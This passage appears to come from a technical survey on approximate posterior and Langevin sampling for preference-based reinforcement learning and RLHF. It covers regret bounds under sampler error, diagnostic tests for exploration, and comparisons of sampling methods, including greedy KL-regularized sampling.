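Neither theorem applies directly to comparisons, because the logistic loss is not quadratic and the draws are no longer normal. Randomized Preference Optimization allows a simple workaround because its target distribution is already Gaussian. The argument here is a short derivation, not a published theorem.

The agent fits θ̂ by logistic regression as usual. It then runs the chain on the quadratic

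U(θ) = (θ − θ̂)ᵀ V (θ − θ̂) / (2β_t²),

where β_t is the width of the Gaussian. The chain starts at θ̂ in every round, and the step size is β_t² divided by twice the largest eigenvalue of V. After ρ steps, rounded up, the draw is exactly normal and centred on θ̂. Its variance lies between 63% and 133% of the target variance in every direction.

Both conditions of Abeille and Lazaric then hold. The component of the noise in any given direction reaches 1 with probability at least 10%, and the noise vector is at most 15% longer than usual. The regret bound of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore still holds, with a constant less than twice as large. Restarting at θ̂ also prevents noise from carrying over from the previous round, so the previous policy remains a valid opponent.

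The chain takes only ρ steps, with no log T factor, because a constant-factor error is good enough. Each step multiplies a vector by V, which takes d² operations, while a direct Gaussian draw takes about d³. The chain therefore saves computation only if ρ is clearly smaller than d, which is rare except in very high dimensions.

### When the proof uses the target distribution itself

The bounds for PbTS and FGTS.CDB assume exact draws, and no published theorem extends them to inexact ones. Below are three original estimates of how much regret a sampler error of ε adds. In each, ε bounds the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and its target, given the record and any starting state of the chain. A warm-started chain must therefore run until its distribution is within ε of the target, whatever the previous draw was.

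The crudest estimate treats the exact agent's theorem as a black box. Suppose an exact agent and an approximate agent face the same judge. While their records agree, they have the same target distributions, and it is possible to pair their draws so that each pair differs with probability at most ε. With two draws per round, the records part with probability at most 2ε in any one round. If they part at round t, the approximate agent loses at most L in each remaining round, where L is the largest possible loss per round. Summing over t gives an added regret of at most

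L · T² · ε.

To keep this near √T, ε has to be of order T^(−3/2). For T = 10,000 this is 10⁻⁶.

The estimate is pessimistic because it writes off the whole run after one wrong draw. A wrong draw produces one poor comparison, and the agent can still learn from the record afterwards. The proof of Li and colleagues allows for this, because its potential measures how well the target distribution explains whatever comparisons the agent has made. Write p for the target of one of the two draws in FGTS.CDB and q for the distribution that the sampler really draws from. The proof then changes as follows:

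1. The split of the loss into an estimation error and a feel-good term is algebra. It holds for any θ, provided the agent shows the best response under that θ.
2. The decoupling inequality holds for every distribution, so the fresh draw θ̃ can come from q. The same replacement works in the feel-good term, because the two draws are independent given the record.
3. The potential bounds the average of c⟨θ̃ − θ*, x⟩² − F(θ̃) only when θ̃ comes from p, so here the proof has to switch from q to p. With features of length at most 1 and parameters of length at most B, the squared error is at most 16B² and F lies between −4B and 4B. The switch therefore costs at most ε(16B²c + 8B).
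4. The later steps concern the target distribution and the judge's answers. They hold for any sequence of responses the agent might have shown.

(The target gives no weight to parameters longer than B. If the chain ends outside that ball, the agent can move the draw to the nearest point inside, which does not increase the error.)

The weight c is inversely proportional to the weight μ of the feel-good term. The theorem sets μ to order 1/√T, so c grows like √T. With the theorem's settings, the added regret over T rounds is at most

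εT · (2.2B²e^(−B)√T + 8B),

counting the average loss of the two responses. It stays near √T if ε is of order 1/T. With B = 1, T = 10,000 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the formula gives 90, compared with √T = 100. For the same ε, the first estimate gives 20,000, which is the most that the agent could lose in any case.

The Bayesian bound for PbTS holds with a larger error. Given the record, the true model follows the posterior, so the best value under an approximate draw falls short of the true best value by at most Lε on average. The approximate draw is also at most ε more likely than an exact draw to land outside the set of plausible models. Each effect adds at most Lε to the regret of its own round and does not carry over to later rounds. The rest of the proof concerns the policies the agent ran, so the approximation adds at most 2LTε to the total regret. An error of order 1/√T is enough, because the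 added regret is then of order L√T.

| Argument | Regret added | Error that keeps it near √T | For T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing whole runs | T²ε | T^(−3/2) | 10⁻⁶ |
| Proof for FGTS.CDB | T^(3/2)ε | T^(−1) | 10⁻⁴ |
| Proof for PbTS, averaged over the prior | Tε | T^(−1/2) | 10⁻² |

Convergence results for samplers often bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the divergence, so a divergence of 2 × 10⁻⁸ guarantees a total variation distance of at most 10⁻⁴. In one dimension, a variance only 0.03% too large is enough to reach that divergence.

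### An error that stays constant

No bound on the added regret that holds for every sampler with error ε can be smaller than order Tε. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. An agent chooses between a good action with mean reward 1 and a bad one with mean reward 0. The sampler draws the good action's mean from the exact posterior. It does the same for the bad action, except that with a small probability it returns 2. When that happens, the agent almost always picks the bad action.

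If that probability is always 1%, the agent loses about 100 over 10,000 rounds and 10,000 over a million, so regret grows in proportion to T. If it is 1/√t in round t, the agent loses about 200 over 10,000 rounds.

Mazumdar and colleagues let the error shrink as n^(−α), where n counts the tries of the bad action. Regret then grows faster than their lower bound of order T^(1−α), because the agent rarely tries the bad action and n is much smaller than the round number t. With an error of 1/n, the number of tries grows like √(2T), about 141 after 10,000 rounds. An error of order 1/n, their condition for logarithmic regret, is therefore not sufficient by itself.

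Their example builds on a result of Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), who showed that an inference error that never shrinks can make regret grow in proportion to T. Forced exploration, in which the agent sometimes shows the judge a randomly chosen pair regardless of what it has drawn, may fix this, depending on the direction of the error.

Suppose the exact posterior ranks policy C first in one draw out of 44, and the sampler never does. The sampler's error is only 2.3%, but the agent never tries C, so if C is better, the agent's regret grows in proportion to T. With forced exploration at rate 1/√t, the agent makes about 200 random comparisons in 10,000 rounds, and some of them provide evidence about C.

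The evidence helps only if the sampler responds to it, and one way to guarantee this is a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sampler's distribution from the posterior. Let p_bad be the posterior probability that a bad policy is best, and q_bad the probability that the sampler ranks it first. If the divergence is at most D, then

q_bad ≤ (D + 0.69) / log(1/p_bad).

As comparisons accumulate, p_bad falls exponentially, so q_bad approaches zero even if D stays constant. With D = 1 and p_bad = 10⁻²⁰, q_bad is at most 3.7%. The losses from forced comparisons and from the sampler's errors both grow more slowly than T.

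Forced exploration cannot repair a sampler that keeps adding probability to bad options, as in the example with the value 2. More evidence does not remove the extra 1%, and the random comparisons only add regret. Such a sampler can have a small total variation distance from the posterior, and the divergence of the posterior from the sampler's distribution (the same measure with the roles swapped) can also be small. With a divergence of 0.01 in that direction, the sampler can still choose a bad policy 1% of the time forever. A Langevin chain with a fixed step size eventually behaves this way, as it did in the one-parameter example after 2,500 comparisons.

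With trajectories, random actions also work poorly as forced exploration, because they may almost never reach the relevant behaviour, as in the chain example of Osband and colleagues. It is better to use the pure-exploration rule of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues in the forced rounds.

### How many Langevin steps this takes

Ishfaq and colleagues prove a formula for the chain's distribution when the target is Gaussian, which gives the number of steps needed to reach a required error. The table lists these step counts for the plain posterior in the example with policies A, B and C, where the curvature after 99 comparisons is about 21 along the first feature and 1 along the second. The chain starts one posterior width from the mode along the second feature. Half of the permitted error is for excess variance and half is for the influence of the starting point. Metropolis correction removes the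 excess variance in the long run, so the step size can stay at 0.016.

| Permitted error | Steps without correction | Steps with Metropolis correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2,200 | 250 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 460,000 | 550 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 69 million | 850 |

These are estimates, since the logistic posterior is not exactly Gaussian and the correction column accounts only roughly for rejected steps, but the pattern should hold more widely. Without correction, the step size must shrink in proportion to the permitted error ε, so the number of steps grows roughly as 1/ε. If ε = 1/T, doubling the number of rounds more than doubles the steps in each round. With correction, the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

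The correction uses every recorded comparison at every sampler step. With 10,000 comparisons and 550 steps, each draw requires about 5.5 million predictions for the correction and as many again for the gradients. This is feasible for a linear reward, but a reward network that scores 150-step trajectories would need more than a billion evaluations per draw.

The table leaves out a difficulty with FGTS.CDB. Its bonus can make the log density non-concave, and it makes the gradient jump wherever the best response changes. The bonus adds up over the rounds, but at the weight in the theorem it stays small compared with the evidence from the judge's answers along directions the agent has tested often.

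### Measuring the error by distance instead

The requirements for FGTS.CDB are sufficient but probably stricter than necessary, because total variation distance counts all misplaced probability equally, wherever it lies. In the example with two actions, the extra 1% did damage because it was far from the truth. A sampling distribution that is slightly too wide can have a larger total variation error and do almost no harm, because its samples predict nearly the same rewards as samples from the exact posterior.

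The Wasserstein distance measures this difference. It is based on pairing each draw from the sampler with a draw from the target so that the pairs are as close as possible overall. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the root-mean-square distance between the paired draws, and higher orders p give more weight to large distances.

A further original derivation shows that the proof for FGTS.CDB also works with this measure. Suppose the Wasserstein-2 distance in round t is at most w/√t, for a constant w. Moving θ̃ a distance s changes the feel-good term by at most 2s, so switching from q to p adds at most 4w√T over the run. The squared error of an approximate draw is at most twice that of the paired exact draw plus 8s². The factor of two doubles the dimension term in the bound, and the 8s² term adds an amount of order w²√T log T. With B = 1, w = 1 and T = 10,000, the two additions come to about 600,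 and the bound is still of order d√T.

With w = 1, the distance in the example can be about 0.1 after 99 comparisons. A chain without Metropolis correction reaches this in roughly 150 steps with δ = 0.016, compared with 460,000 steps for a total variation error of 10⁻⁴. Along well-tested directions, where the posterior is about 1/√t wide, this condition allows a constant-factor error, as the optimism proofs do. Along an untested direction, the posterior keeps its full width of 1, and the chain must be accurate to within 0.01 by round 10,000. The untested directions therefore determine the number of steps.

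### Logarithmic regret with a fixed number of steps

Mazumdar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to prove that a Langevin sampler can match exact Thompson sampling with computation per round that does not grow with T. They study a bandit in which every action has its own parameters and the agent observes numerical rewards. The agent runs a separate warm-started chain for each action, with a step size proportional to 1/n after n tries of that action, and keeps the number of steps and the minibatch size constant. If the chain started from the prior each time, the number of steps would have to grow like log n.

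This works because two changes offset each other. The posterior narrows as 1/√n, so the chain has to become more accurate, but successive posteriors also get closer together, so the previous state is a better starting point. The proof shows that the Wasserstein distance of any order p stays below a constant times the posterior's width. This excludes a lump of probability far from the truth, like the one in their example, because it would make the high-order distances large.

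The chain's draws don't vary enough for the proof, so the agent adds normal noise before it chooses an action. In the analysis of exact sampling, the corresponding step multiplies the posterior variance by 8dC³, where d is the number of parameters per action and C measures how uneven the curvature of the log density is. With the added noise, regret grows like log T, with a factor of one over the gap between the best action and the others, as it does with exact sampling from the widened posterior.

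The proof for TS-SA, the method by Wang and colleagues that takes one Langevin step per new reward, bounds the error of the stored estimate instead of comparing the sampler with the posterior. It shows that the estimate stays within order 1/√n of the true parameter and, like the optimism proofs, requires the added noise to have a variance well above the squared error of the estimate. The worst-case regret is of order √(KT) for K actions, up to logarithms, and logarithmic if the gaps are fixed.

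The logarithmic bound has large constants. With ten actions, a gap of 1 and normal rewards of variance 1, it takes at least about two million rounds to fall below the largest possible regret. TS-SA did well in the simulations, which ran for 10,000 rounds. But when Wang and colleagues added too little noise to meet the noise condition, regret grew almost in proportion to the number of rounds. The same happened when the algorithm began with too few tries of each action, and they recommend about 20 tries of each.

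### Log-concavity

Both results for separate actions assume that the density of a single observation is strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of the density, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards at least at some fixed rate m > 0 in every direction. The density then has a single peak, and the gradient always pulls the chain back towards it at a speed determined by m.

A single comparison does not meet this condition because its log likelihood depends on θ only through ⟨θ, x⟩, so it is flat in every direction perpendicular to the feature difference x. Xu and colleagues make the same objection about linear rewards with normal noise. The assumptions also require the observations to have a smooth log-concave density, which an answer of 0 or 1 does not have.

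With a single parameter, the first condition holds if the reward difference is bounded, but sampling requires a lot of computation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature of one comparison lies between 1/κ and 1/4, where κ is the flatness constant. The number of Langevin steps in the theorem of Mazumdar and colleagues grows with the square of the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound. Ignoring constant factors, this squared ratio is about 1,400 for a largest reward gap of 5 and about 30 million for a gap of 10.

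With a linear reward and a standard normal prior, the posterior given all comparisons is strongly log-concave with m = 1, although the likelihood of a single comparison is not. The prior supplies this curvature equally in all directions. This explains why Langevin chains converge for logistic rewards, as Xu and colleagues note for their own method, though they don't derive a regret bound for logistic rewards from it. While m stays at 1, the largest curvature grows with the number of comparisons. After 10,000 comparisons of one pair with |x| = 1, the ratio of the largest curvature to m can reach about 2,500, and the number of steps needed grows with that ratio.

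With a neural network, the posterior can fail to be log-concave even under a normal prior. Take a network with one input z and two hidden units, whose reward is max(0, 3z) + max(0, −3z) = 3|z|. Swapping the two units changes the weights from (3, −3) to (−3, 3) but leaves the reward the same, so both settings have the same posterior density. A log-concave density would have to be at least as high halfway between them. But both weights are zero there, so the network predicts zero reward everywhere, and the density is lower once the data clearly favor 3|z|.

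The log prior density is 9 units higher at the point halfway between the two settings than at either setting. If the true reward is 3|z| and the judge compares inputs z = 1 and z = 0, each answer shifts the log posterior density by about 0.5 on average in favour of the two settings. After about 18 comparisons, the posterior has a peak at each setting and a dip between them, which deepens with further comparisons.

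The log-Sobolev inequality is a weaker condition than log-concavity. It requires only that the Langevin process approach its target at some exponential rate, and it allows densities with several peaks. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) studies Langevin posterior sampling for reinforcement learning under this condition and proves that regret grows more slowly than T. It describes earlier guarantees for Langevin methods in this setting as limited to special cases, like linear function approximation or linear control problems with strongly log-concave distributions. For networks, the condition helps less than it seems to, because the rate may be exponentially small in the depth of the dips between peaks. The theorem then still holds, but sampling takes far more steps than any computer could run.

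### No published bound for comparisons

There appears to be no published regret bound for learning from comparisons that accounts for the error of a Langevin sampler. Li and colleagues run FGTS.CDB with Langevin steps in practice, but their theorem assumes exact draws, as does Feng and Fu's theorem for trajectories. The theorems that do account for Langevin error all concern numerical rewards.

For linear rewards, the missing theorem does not look hard to prove. For Randomized Preference Optimization, it already follows from the derivation for a chain that restarts at the fit, under the same assumptions about the planner. For FGTS.CDB, the remaining step is to prove a convergence bound for a target with kinks and a non-concave bonus. With a fixed network and a linear last layer, the same arguments apply to the last-layer weights if the true reward is linear in the network's features. The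 proofs no longer apply once the agent retrains the network, because its features change.

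## Testing a sampler and choosing a method

Most samplers used on comparison data are not covered by any theorem, so anyone who builds one has to test it. The two main faults are underexploration, where the agent stops trying policies that the judge's answers have not ruled out, and overexploration, where it keeps trying policies that they have. The four checks below should be run in order, because the last one, regret, is easy to misread without the others.

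### Comparing the draws with a reference

With one or two parameters, a grid gives the target distribution almost exactly. With a few dozen, a very long Metropolis-corrected Langevin chain can serve as the reference if several chains from different starting points agree. The reference must have the same target as the sampler. This target is the widened Gaussian for Randomized Preference Optimization, and it includes the feel-good term for FGTS.CDB.

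The most useful quantity to compare is the share of draws that rank each policy first, because the draws affect the agent's behaviour only through this ranking. Suppose the reference ranks a policy first in one draw out of 44. In 10,000 draws, a correct sampler would rank it first about 227 times, give or take 15. PSPL's refits with Bernoulli(0.75) weights would rank it first about three times, and so underexplore. An overexploring sampler often ranks a policy first that the reference almost never puts first. The chain with a fixed step size did this with policy B in the one-parameter example after 2,500 comparisons.

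The sampler should be tested on more than one record, since that same chain was accurate after ten comparisons. The test should include a record as long as the longest planned run, one in which the judge always gave the same answer, and one with a direction the judge has never tested.

A calibration test needs no reference. The tester draws a true θ from the prior, simulates the judge's answers, runs the sampler on them and checks whether the true reward gap for a pair lies inside the central 90% of the sampled gaps. Over many repetitions, this interval misses the true gap 10% of the time for an exact posterior sampler. If the posterior is roughly normal, it misses 34% of the time for refits with 0.58 times the right spread and 0.1% of the time for draws with twice the right spread. Two hundred repetitions are enough to distinguish these three cases.

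These tests detect only large errors. With 10,000 draws, they detect errors of about one percentage point, which is roughly what the PbTS proof allows over 10,000 rounds. Detecting the 10⁻⁴ error that the FGTS.CDB proof allows would take about 100 million draws.

### Measuring the spread of predicted preferences

A reward network has no reference, but the designer can still measure how much the draws disagree. Each draw predicts a probability that the judge will prefer one option to another. The standard deviation of this probability across draws is 0 if they all agree and 0.5 if half are certain of one option and half of the other. The table gives this standard deviation for the example with policies A, B and C, where A beat B in 72 of 99 comparisons and nobody has compared C with either.

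| Sampler | A against B, 99 answers | C against B, no answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Refits without prior draws | 0.04 | 0 |
| Gaussian with width β = 13 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

The second row shows underexploration, where the spread on an unseen pair is no larger than on a familiar one. The last row shows overexploration. After 99 answers, the wide Gaussian's spread on A and B is as large as the exact posterior's spread on a pair nobody has compared.

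Several answers about C and B are needed to show which sampler is right, because all three predict 50% on average for a single answer. Suppose the judge compares C with B ten times and prefers C eight times. The probability of those ten answers, averaged over the draws, is 0.0021 for the exact posterior, 0.00098 for refits without prior draws and 0.00043 for the wide Gaussian. This probability is lower when the draws have too little or too much spread. The calculation assumes independent answers, so with human judges it is better to use ten different pairs that differ in the same way.

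Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compute the same spread for a language model's responses. Their reward model has 100 heads, small networks that each use the same large network's output to predict the judge's choice. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, they sampled sixteen responses. The heads agreed most about "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." and least about "positive" against "Neutral." Checking these extreme pairs is a quick test of whether the spread follows meaning rather than wording. The heads in this example had not yet been trained on any of the judge's choices, so it does not show whether the spread shrinks in the right places during training.

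### Checking that the draws are independent

Several algorithms, including FGTS.CDB and Dueling Posterior Sampling, compare the policies of two draws that should be independent given the record. To test this, the tester freezes the record, runs the sampler for a few hundred rounds, and correlates the reward gaps that the two draws predict for each of several pairs. The correlations should be close to zero. The record must be frozen because, during training, both draws depend on the same changing fit and can be correlated even if they are independent given the record.

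The rate at which draws disagree is a simpler test. If each draw ranks B above A with probability p, two independent draws disagree in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of rounds. In the one-parameter example this fraction is 24%, but neighbouring states of one chain disagreed in only 3% of rounds. A rate this low means underexploration, which is also visible in the design matrix, because the matrix stops growing while the draws are still widely spread.

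Disagreement above 24% is a sign of overexploration. Drawing one parameter and its mirror image on the other side of the fit would raise disagreement to 28%, which does little harm. An agent that redraws until the two options differ has 100% disagreement. This saves the judge's time if only the final policy matters, but if regret counts both options, the agent incurs regret from an inferior option in every round.

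When the opponent is the previous round's policy, the same test applies to successive draws. After 1,000 comparisons of A with B, draws from a warm-started chain with a step size of 0.4/n and 50 steps per round have a correlation between rounds below 0.02 along the first feature but 0.98 along the second, so about a hundred rounds give as much variety in C's reward as one independent draw. The test therefore needs to include pairs that involve untested features.

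### Varying the step size and the chain length

The last check runs the whole agent against a simulated judge whose reward is known, so that the tester can measure regret. The tester first halves the step size and doubles the number of steps, which keeps the chain's total movement about the same. If regret falls, the excess variance from large steps was probably making the agent overexplore. The tester then doubles only the number of steps. If regret falls, the chain was lagging behind its target. The settings are adequate when neither change affects regret by more than it varies between runs.

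Plotting cumulative regret separately for each run helps distinguish overexploration from underexploration. An overexploring agent loses a similar amount per round in every run, and the curves do not flatten. When an agent underexplores, most curves flatten early, but a few continue as straight lines because the agent has settled on a poor policy. If this happens in one run out of ten, the chance of not seeing it is 59% with five runs and 4% with thirty.

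Regret alone can mislead, because a worse sampler often has lower regret on an easy problem. The test therefore needs a problem where underexploration leads to high regret, such as the wheel bandit in Anand and Liaw's benchmark. Each round presents a random point in a unit disc and five actions. One safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2. The other four give about 1.0, except that beyond an inner radius one of them gives about 50, and which one depends on the quadrant. With an inner radius of 0.95, about 10% of the points lie outside it, and an agent that always takes the safe action has a regret of about 24,000 over 5,000 rounds.

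### The benchmark by Anand and Liaw

Anand and Liaw compared feel-good sampling with plain Thompson sampling under many samplers. They report eleven benchmarks in the abstract but eight in the conclusion. The main results cover three synthetic problems with ten runs each and six real datasets with five runs each, mostly over 10,000 rounds. The linear problems have five actions and a closed-form posterior, and the logistic problem has 50 actions and success-or-failure rewards. In the real datasets, the agent guesses an example's class and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. The reward model for these datasets is a neural network. All feedback is numerical rewards, not comparisons.

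The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the final regret over runs. The epsilon-greedy agent acts on its fitted model but chooses at random in a small share of rounds. The bonus weight λ is 0.5 in the synthetic problems.

| Problem | Plain Langevin | Langevin with feel-good bonus | Epsilon-greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 20 parameters | 63 ± 10 | 213 ± 126 | 19,879 ± 7,454 |
| Linear, 40 parameters | 129 ± 16 | 164 ± 22 | 31,171 ± 2,764 |
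| Logistic, 20 parameters | 203 ± 44 | 185 ± 38 | 2,899 ± 678 |
| Adult | 2,457 ± 37 | 3,505 ± 2,258 | 2,658 ± 363 |
| Covertype | 7,594 ± 892 | 7,568 ± 455 | 4,629 ± 132 |
| Magic Telescope | 2,220 ± 41 | 2,198 ± 168 | 2,005 ± 54 |
| Mushroom | 351 ± 54 | 435 ± 120 | 154 ± 34 |
| Shuttle | 210 ± 49 | 214 ± 52 | 372 ± 426 |
| MNIST | 1,706 ± 554 | 2,882 ± 1,495 | 1,905 ± 379 |

According to the abstract, feel-good sampling generally beats plain sampling in linear and logistic problems and tends to be weaker with neural networks. The neural results clearly support the second claim, since the feel-good bonus lowered regret by at most 1% and raised it by up to 69%. The large standard deviation on Adult suggests that some runs failed outright.

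The evidence for the linear half is weak. In the linear problem with 20 parameters, regret was 63, 63, 51, 236 and 613 for λ = 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The improvement at λ = 0.1 is about two standard errors and was found in a search over many settings. It disappeared when the chain had a Metropolis correction (regret was 61 without the bonus and 64 with it). In the logistic problem, the improvement of 18 is smaller than the standard deviation of either agent's regret.

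Anand and Liaw conclude that larger bonuses help when posterior samples are accurate and hurt when sampling noise dominates. In their linear problem, however, λ = 1 also raised the regret of the corrected chain, their most accurate sampler, to 528. A likelier explanation for the harm is that the bonuses were too large. Zhang's theorem uses a λ of order 1/√T, which is 0.01 here if constants are ignored, and at that value the bonus neither helped nor hurt.

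Lower regret also did not mean a more accurate sampler. Exact Gaussian draws had a regret of 115 in the linear problem with 20 parameters, almost twice that of plain Langevin. The width of the draws probably explains this, because the Langevin runs used a schedule that changes the width over time. When Anand and Liaw fixed the inverse temperature at 1, Langevin's regret rose to 94.

### When acting on the fitted reward is enough

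Epsilon-greedy beat plain Langevin sampling on three of the six real datasets, which raises the question of whether an agent needs posterior draws at all. For RLHF, work from 2025 and 2026 gives conditions under which it does not. In RLHF the agent usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π₀, typically the language model before RLHF:

E[r(a)] − (1/η) · KL(π, π₀).

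Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a larger η means a weaker penalty. For a fitted reward r̂, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(η r̂(a)).

With rewards between 0 and 1, this formula changes a response's probability by at most a factor of e^η in either direction. If η = 1, even the response with the lowest fitted reward keeps at least 37% of its reference probability. The agent therefore keeps trying everything that the reference policy produces, even without noise added to the reward.

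Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study an agent that fits the reward by maximum likelihood, draws one response from this policy and its opponent from π₀, and repeats. They prove that regret grows only like log T, times e^η and the eluder dimension of the reward class. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove the eluder dimension. For N candidate reward functions, their bound is of order

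η e^(2η) · log T · log(NT),

up to the failure probability. They prove it first for numerical rewards, in three steps:

1. The regret of a round is at most η times the average squared error of the fitted reward, under a policy that lies between the agent's policy and the best one. The error enters squared because a small change in the reward shifts the regularized policy only slightly.
2. Any two policies of this form differ by a factor of at most e^(2η) in the probability of each response. The data from earlier rounds therefore cover the responses that matter now, and the squared error in round t is at most of order e^(2η) log(NT)/t.
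3. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T.

The first weakness of greedy sampling is the exponential factor η e^(2η), which is 7.4 at η = 1 and 110,000 at η = 5. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) gives a lower bound of order ηK log T for K options, which an optimistic algorithm matches up to logarithms. It lists no matching lower bound for greedy sampling, so the factor may be partly an artefact of the analysis. But greedy sampling can still fail at large η, because a small difference in fitted reward can nearly rule out a response. At η = 100, a fitted shortfall of 0.1 divides a response's odds of being sampled by 22,000. Wang, Hong and Wang simulated three contexts and three actions with numerical rewards, over 5,000 rounds and ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic agent at small and moderate η,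 and higher regret once η was large.

η also depends on the scale of the reward. If rewards range over 10 units and the penalty has weight 1, the η in the theorem is 10. The proofs for the Bradley–Terry model assume a range of 1, which implies a noisy judge.

The second weakness is coverage. The theorem requires π₀ to give every response a positive probability, but an agent loses little under the regularized objective by neglecting responses that π₀ almost never produces. Suppose an agent applies this approach to the chain of Osband and colleagues, with 20 states and a reference policy that moves at random. The reference policy takes the rewarded path with probability 1 in 524,288. With η = 1, the regularized optimum takes that path at most 2.7 times as often as the reference policy, so an agent can have almost no regret against that optimum and practically never reach the reward. For the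 optimum to take the path half the time, η must be about 13, which makes η e^(2η) about 4 trillion.

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, avoid the exponential factor and allow any strongly convex penalty, not only the Kullback–Leibler divergence. However, they assume that the agent has an exploration policy whose responses cover all d feature directions, and the opponent follows that policy in every round. The agent therefore explores deliberately through its opponent, whose losses their regret does not count. Wu and colleagues also leave out the opponent's losses. In the logarithmic bound of Lee and colleagues, the factor that depends on dimension and coverage is at least 3.2 million with 20 features.

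A third result concerns only the response that the fitted reward ranks highest. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves that this response's total regret stays bounded over any number of rounds if the best response leads the next by a fixed margin under every reward in the class. In a simulation with six actions, η between 1 and 3 and a uniform reference policy, its regret per round was close to zero before round 100. Kang selected the simulated problem to have a clear winner, searching random instances until one had a margin of at least 0.2 in every context.

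In Wu and colleagues' experiments with six actions and η = 1, greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret than optimism. The case against added randomness is therefore strong when the penalty is strong and the reference already produces good responses, but weak for trajectories that the reference rarely reaches.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Work in each round | Rewards covered | Regret proof | Tests |
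|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized Preference Optimization | logistic regression, one Gaussian draw, one planning run | linear, over trajectories | worst case, given a planner with a guarantee | simulated cart, with less noise than the proof needs |
| PR-LSVI | logistic regression, one linear regression per step of the episode | linear reward and transitions | worst case, with polynomial running time | none in the main text |
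| PbTS | exact draws of reward and transitions, one planning run | general classes with small eluder dimension | average over the prior | none in the main text |
| Bootstrapped PSPL | two refits on reweighted data, two planning runs | any reward that software can fit | for exact draws only | RiverSwim, MountainCar |
| FGTS.CDB with Langevin steps | two chains over the whole record | linear, with an extension to other classes | worst case, exact draws, single responses | simulated judges with 5 to 15 features, choice of language models |
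| Ensemble of reward heads | one update per head | neural networks | none for networks | language models with simulated judges |
| Greedy sampling with a penalty | one fit | general classes | logarithmic, against the regularized optimum, single responses | simulations with a few actions |

### A linear reward on 20 features

Suppose an agent learns from trajectory comparisons, its reward is linear in 20 features, and it can plan for any given reward. The best starting point is to sample from a Gaussian centered on the logistic fit. The covariance can be the inverse of the loss curvature, λI + Σ σ′ x xᵀ, rather than of the design matrix, because the curvature gives less weight to comparisons with near-certain answers. Factoring a 20 × 20 matrix takes about 3,000 operations, whereas one Langevin step over 1,000 comparisons takes about 40,000. A Langevin chain would add computation and a source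 of error.

The Gaussian is least accurate when the judge's answers are unanimous, and in that case it explores more than the exact posterior. If A has won all ten comparisons in the one-parameter example, the Gaussian ranks B first in 0.6% of draws, compared with 0.24% for the exact posterior.

The width of the draw is the setting that needs testing. A policy two posterior standard deviations behind the best one outranks it in 2.3% of draws at the posterior's own width, in 16% at twice that width, and in 33% at √20 times that width, roughly the inflation used in worst-case proofs. It makes sense to start with the posterior's width and widen it only if some runs get stuck on a test problem with a safe, uninformative option. The worst-case guarantee requires the design matrix and the full β_t of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, which lead to much more exploration.

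The second policy can come from a second draw, or from the previous round if planning takes too long. Epsilon-greedy is a poor substitute for posterior sampling here. In Anand and Liaw's linear problem with 20 parameters, its regret was at least fifty times that of every posterior sampler.

### A reward network on language-model responses

For a reward network that scores a language model's responses, the baseline should be greedy sampling with the penalty, because the training objective already contains the penalty and the method needs no extra networks. Before adding anything, the designer should draw perhaps sixteen responses from the reference model for each of a few hundred prompts and see how often at least one is good. If that is rare, a better sampler for the reward won't help, because it can only choose among responses that the language model produces. Truncated sampling limits those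 responses further. Asghari and colleagues choose each next token from the five most likely, which gives most responses a probability of exactly zero and so breaks the coverage assumption in the proofs for greedy sampling.

If good responses do occur but the judge's answers are expensive, an ensemble of heads is the natural method to try next. Asghari and colleagues attach one to a reward model with nine billion parameters, which increases the parameter count by well under 5%. Each head sums a trained network and a prior function. For every prompt, the language model writes sixteen responses, and the judge compares the two for which the predicted preference varies most across heads. This rule avoids pairs whose answer is nearly certain, unlike Wu and Sun's querying rule.

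With fewer than 20,000 simulated answers, this agent matched one that had learned offline from 200,000. But most of that comparison is between online and offline learning. The more relevant comparison is with the same online agent choosing a random pair from the sixteen responses. Asghari and colleagues show those results only in a plot, where the ensemble does better. Their simulated judge also follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the projected thousandfold gain in data efficiency at a million answers is extrapolated from fitted curves.

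Langevin sampling of the whole network needs too much computation, and the neural results of Anand and Liaw give no reason to add a feel-good bonus. The ensemble's heads should pass the spread check on prompts outside the training set. Because they all use the same underlying network, they will agree on any two responses it does not distinguish. The final choice should depend on a comparison in which the ensemble and the random-pair agent get the same number of answers from the same judges. If the ensemble does not do better, it should be dropped.
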